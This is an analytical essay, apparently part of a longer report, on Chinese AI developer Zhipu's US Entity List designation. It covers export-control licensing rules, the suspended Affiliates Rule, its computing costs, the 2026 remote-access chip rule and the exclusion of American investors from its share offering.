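Chinese regulators can suspend Zhipu's services, but the US government has more influence over the computers that run them. On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, added Zhipu and nine subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a US licence to provide companies on the list with any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. In its prospectus, Zhipu told investors about the designation and explained the rules at length, but both main passages on the subject omit the US government's reason for acting.

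### The accusation and the reply

BIS explained its decision in a Federal Register notice (2025), accusing the ten companies of advancing China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The notice does not identify a weapon, a military customer or a research project. BIS was more specific about the only other company it added in that notice, a Beijing optics firm that it said was helping to develop lithography technology for advanced chip factories.

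A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The notice doesn't include the facts behind the decision on Zhipu, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case was.

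Zhipu's reply is also hard to check. In a statement dated 15 January 2025, which Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces in full, the company strongly opposed the decision and said it lacked a factual basis. The statement describes Zhipu's university origins, its models and its consumer app, but does not address whether the company had worked with the Chinese military. The red line on lethal autonomous weapons in Zhipu's later ESG report doesn't settle that question either.

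The statement also said that the designation would not materially affect the business because Zhipu had its own core technology for large models. This was a reasonable answer to the fear that Zhipu depended on American models, but a poor one to a restriction on hardware, because a company that designs its own models may still need another company's chips to train them.

In the prospectus's risk factor on export controls, Zhipu warned that such controls could materially harm its business, and it did not repeat that assurance. The difference may reflect legal caution more than a change of mind, because an error in a prospectus carries far more legal risk than one in a press statement.

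The risk factor gives the date of the Entity List designation, the number of companies covered and the effect on purchases. The prospectus's regulatory chapter adds several paragraphs on export law. Neither passage mentions the military accusation, though it could matter to a shareholder. Some funds avoid military suppliers, and a company accused of helping an army would probably find it harder to get off the list than one accused of paperwork errors. Zhipu could have stated both the charge and its denial in two sentences, though the notice was public and the company had an obvious reason not to repeat a charge it rejected.

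### What needs a licence

The licence requirement applies to everything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Zhipu's regulatory chapter describes four groups of items:

- goods, software and technology of US origin, wherever they are
- anything located in the United States or passing through it
- foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled US content
- certain foreign-made goods produced directly with highly controlled US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on it

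For goods going to China, "enough" usually means 25% of the item's value. Only American parts that would need their own licence for export to China count towards this threshold, so ordinary cables and screws don't. A German manufacturer selling Zhipu a $100,000 server would need a licence if it contained $30,000 of controlled American parts. With $20,000 of them, it generally wouldn't, unless the server fell into another group or contained a type of part for which there is no minimum.

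Zhipu's entry on the list covers all items under the regulations, so suppliers need a licence to sell it even everyday American products, such as office laptops, that most Chinese companies can buy without one. BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial, so a supplier can expect a refusal. The listing had less effect on the most powerful AI chips, because the United States already restricted their export to China as a whole.

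A supplier that ships without a licence is liable even if it didn't know it was breaking the rules. Zhipu can also be liable if it helps cause a violation or knowingly takes part in one, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison.

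The restriction applies when a listed company is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. This could complicate Zhipu's on-premise business, where the package price can include computing resources. Zhipu is a party to the purchase if it buys an American-made server to install at a bank, but the problem is much smaller if the bank already owns the server and Zhipu only supplies the model.

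The Entity List designation does not freeze Zhipu's assets or forbid Americans to use its models. Zhipu can still buy foreign goods that fall outside the US regulations, and it can generally use published research and open-source software from the United States.

### Subsidiaries outside the list

Zhipu's corporate chart shows 23 subsidiaries, so at least 14 of them are not on the Entity List. In the prospectus, Zhipu cites BIS guidance that the licence requirement doesn't automatically extend to legally separate affiliates of a company on the list.

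The companies not on the Entity List include the two that Zhipu calls its principal subsidiaries, Beijing Knowledge Xingyao and Tianjin Knowledge Atlas. Zhipu set them up in September and October 2024 with registered capital of RMB300 million and RMB950 million. Both are older than the Entity List designation, so their existence is not evidence that Zhipu created them to get around it. Zhipu also says that, out of caution, it applies its export compliance measures to the whole group. It doesn't describe those measures in either passage, and warns that it can't guarantee they will be followed or be sufficient.

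The legal separation was already less secure than Zhipu suggests. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by companies on the Entity List, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS suspended the rule on 10 November as part of a trade deal between the United States and China. Zhipu's prospectus, published seven weeks later, described the law correctly as it then stood, but its export control passages don't mention the suspended rule.

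This omission was significant because Zhipu owns at least 70% of every subsidiary on the chart. If the suspension had ended on schedule in November 2026, all of them would have come under the same restrictions as their parent. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date to 10 January 2027, so Zhipu's unlisted subsidiaries keep their separate status for about five more weeks, unless BIS extends the suspension again.

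### The computing bill

Zhipu spent RMB1,145.1 million on computing in the first half of 2025, which was 71.8% of its research spending and about six times its revenue. A 10% increase in the price of computing would have added about RMB115 million to that bill, equal to 60% of revenue.

Such an increase could happen without anyone breaking or enforcing a rule against Zhipu. If export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, the cloud companies that own them can charge more. Zhipu warns of a related problem in the prospectus, saying that sanctions or export controls on its suppliers could hurt it even if they don't name Zhipu.

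Zhipu presents itself as well prepared. It says it works with Chinese cloud companies, uses servers in several parts of China and expects no major technical obstacle to changing providers. By June 2025 its models could run on more than 40 major Chinese and foreign chip platforms. Zhipu also writes its own operator libraries, the low-level software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular chip.

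This flexibility is useful, but it doesn't show that Zhipu could replace its best chips. A chip may run a model well enough to answer questions but be slow and expensive to train it on. In this account of its infrastructure, Zhipu doesn't name its providers or say how much of its training used Chinese chips. Switching Chinese cloud companies also helps little if both are short of the same hardware.

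Investors could learn from the prospectus how much Zhipu spent on computing, the most important number here, but it was harder to work out how much of that computing depended on American technology or what Zhipu would do if the supply shrank.

### Renting chips abroad

American controls long focused on where chips were shipped. A Chinese company could rent time on advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without the chips ever entering China.

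In December 2025, Zhipu warned investors that the US government might restrict Chinese companies' use of cloud computing to train AI, through a new law or changes to the export regulations. It cited the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that members of Congress had reintroduced in April 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously supported.

BIS changed the regulations less than a year later. The new rule requires a licence for advanced computing hardware used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) said the change was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

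The new rule is broader than the Entity List in one respect, because it applies to Chinese companies whether or not they are on the list. Zhipu can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary that isn't on the list, since the parent company is in Beijing. The operator of a foreign data centre now has a good reason to turn Zhipu away, or at least to keep its use below whatever counts as "significant".

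The rule also requires licences for advanced computing hardware going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the US. Zhipu stored personal information collected through its overseas website, Z.ai, in Singapore, but it did not necessarily run its models there. Its description of its infrastructure concentrates on China, so the rule may hurt Zhipu less than a Chinese developer that trains mainly in foreign data centres.

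But Zhipu needs more computing power to serve its customers than it did at the time of the prospectus. A bank that runs GLM on its own servers supplies the hardware, while Zhipu has to supply the computing power for every request to its cloud. Cloud services now bring in most of its revenue, so a shortage of computing power could limit sales as well as research.

The warning about rented computing is one of the best in the risk section. It described a specific threat and two ways it could arise, one of which occurred within eleven months. It is far more concrete than the misuse warning, partly because export lawyers had a bill and officials' public statements to draw on.

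### An American fund and the share offering

The Entity List restricts exports, but Zhipu's listing also kept American investors out of the offering. It did so through the US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect in January 2025 and limits American investment in certain Chinese technology companies.

Zhipu's sanctions lawyers advised that its work would ordinarily have required American investors only to notify the Treasury. Because Zhipu was on the Entity List, the rule prohibited them from buying its shares before public trading began, unless an exemption applied. Zhipu therefore excluded US investors from the whole offering. It also used Regulation S, which lets companies sell shares outside the United States without registering them with the American securities regulator.

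An American pension fund could not buy Zhipu shares in the offering at HK$116.20. The lawyers advised that once trading began, the fund could buy the same shares on the exchange without restriction or any duty to report under the rule. At the HK$126 the shares reached on the first morning, a million shares would have cost the fund HK$9.8 million more than at the offering price.

The distinction makes more sense given who receives the money. Zhipu receives what investors pay in the offering and can spend it on research and computing. When the fund buys shares on the exchange, its money goes to the seller. The rule therefore kept Zhipu from raising American capital in the offering but let Americans buy shares later and profit from its success.

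The separation isn't complete, because demand on the exchange raises the share price, which lets a company raise money later by selling fewer shares. In July 2026 Zhipu sold new shares at almost 14 times the IPO price. It is impossible to know how much American buying contributed to that rise, but any contribution helped Zhipu raise more money per share.

The July sale also raises a harder legal question than the original offering. The lawyers had advised that Americans could invest in Zhipu's "publicly traded H Shares after Listing". A fund could argue that this exception covered the new shares because they belonged to a class that was already trading. But buyers in July paid Zhipu directly, as buyers in the original offering had, and the prohibition was meant to stop that kind of funding. A cautious American fund would have wanted its own legal advice before taking part, including on the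 separate limits in US securities law.

Zhipu's share price soared, although the company had warned that the absence of American investors could lower the price and make the shares harder to trade. American participation might have pushed the price higher still, but the exclusion did not prevent Zhipu from raising money. The July sale alone raised more than 25 times what Zhipu had spent on computing in the first half of 2025. Money was no longer the main limit on how much computing Zhipu could buy.
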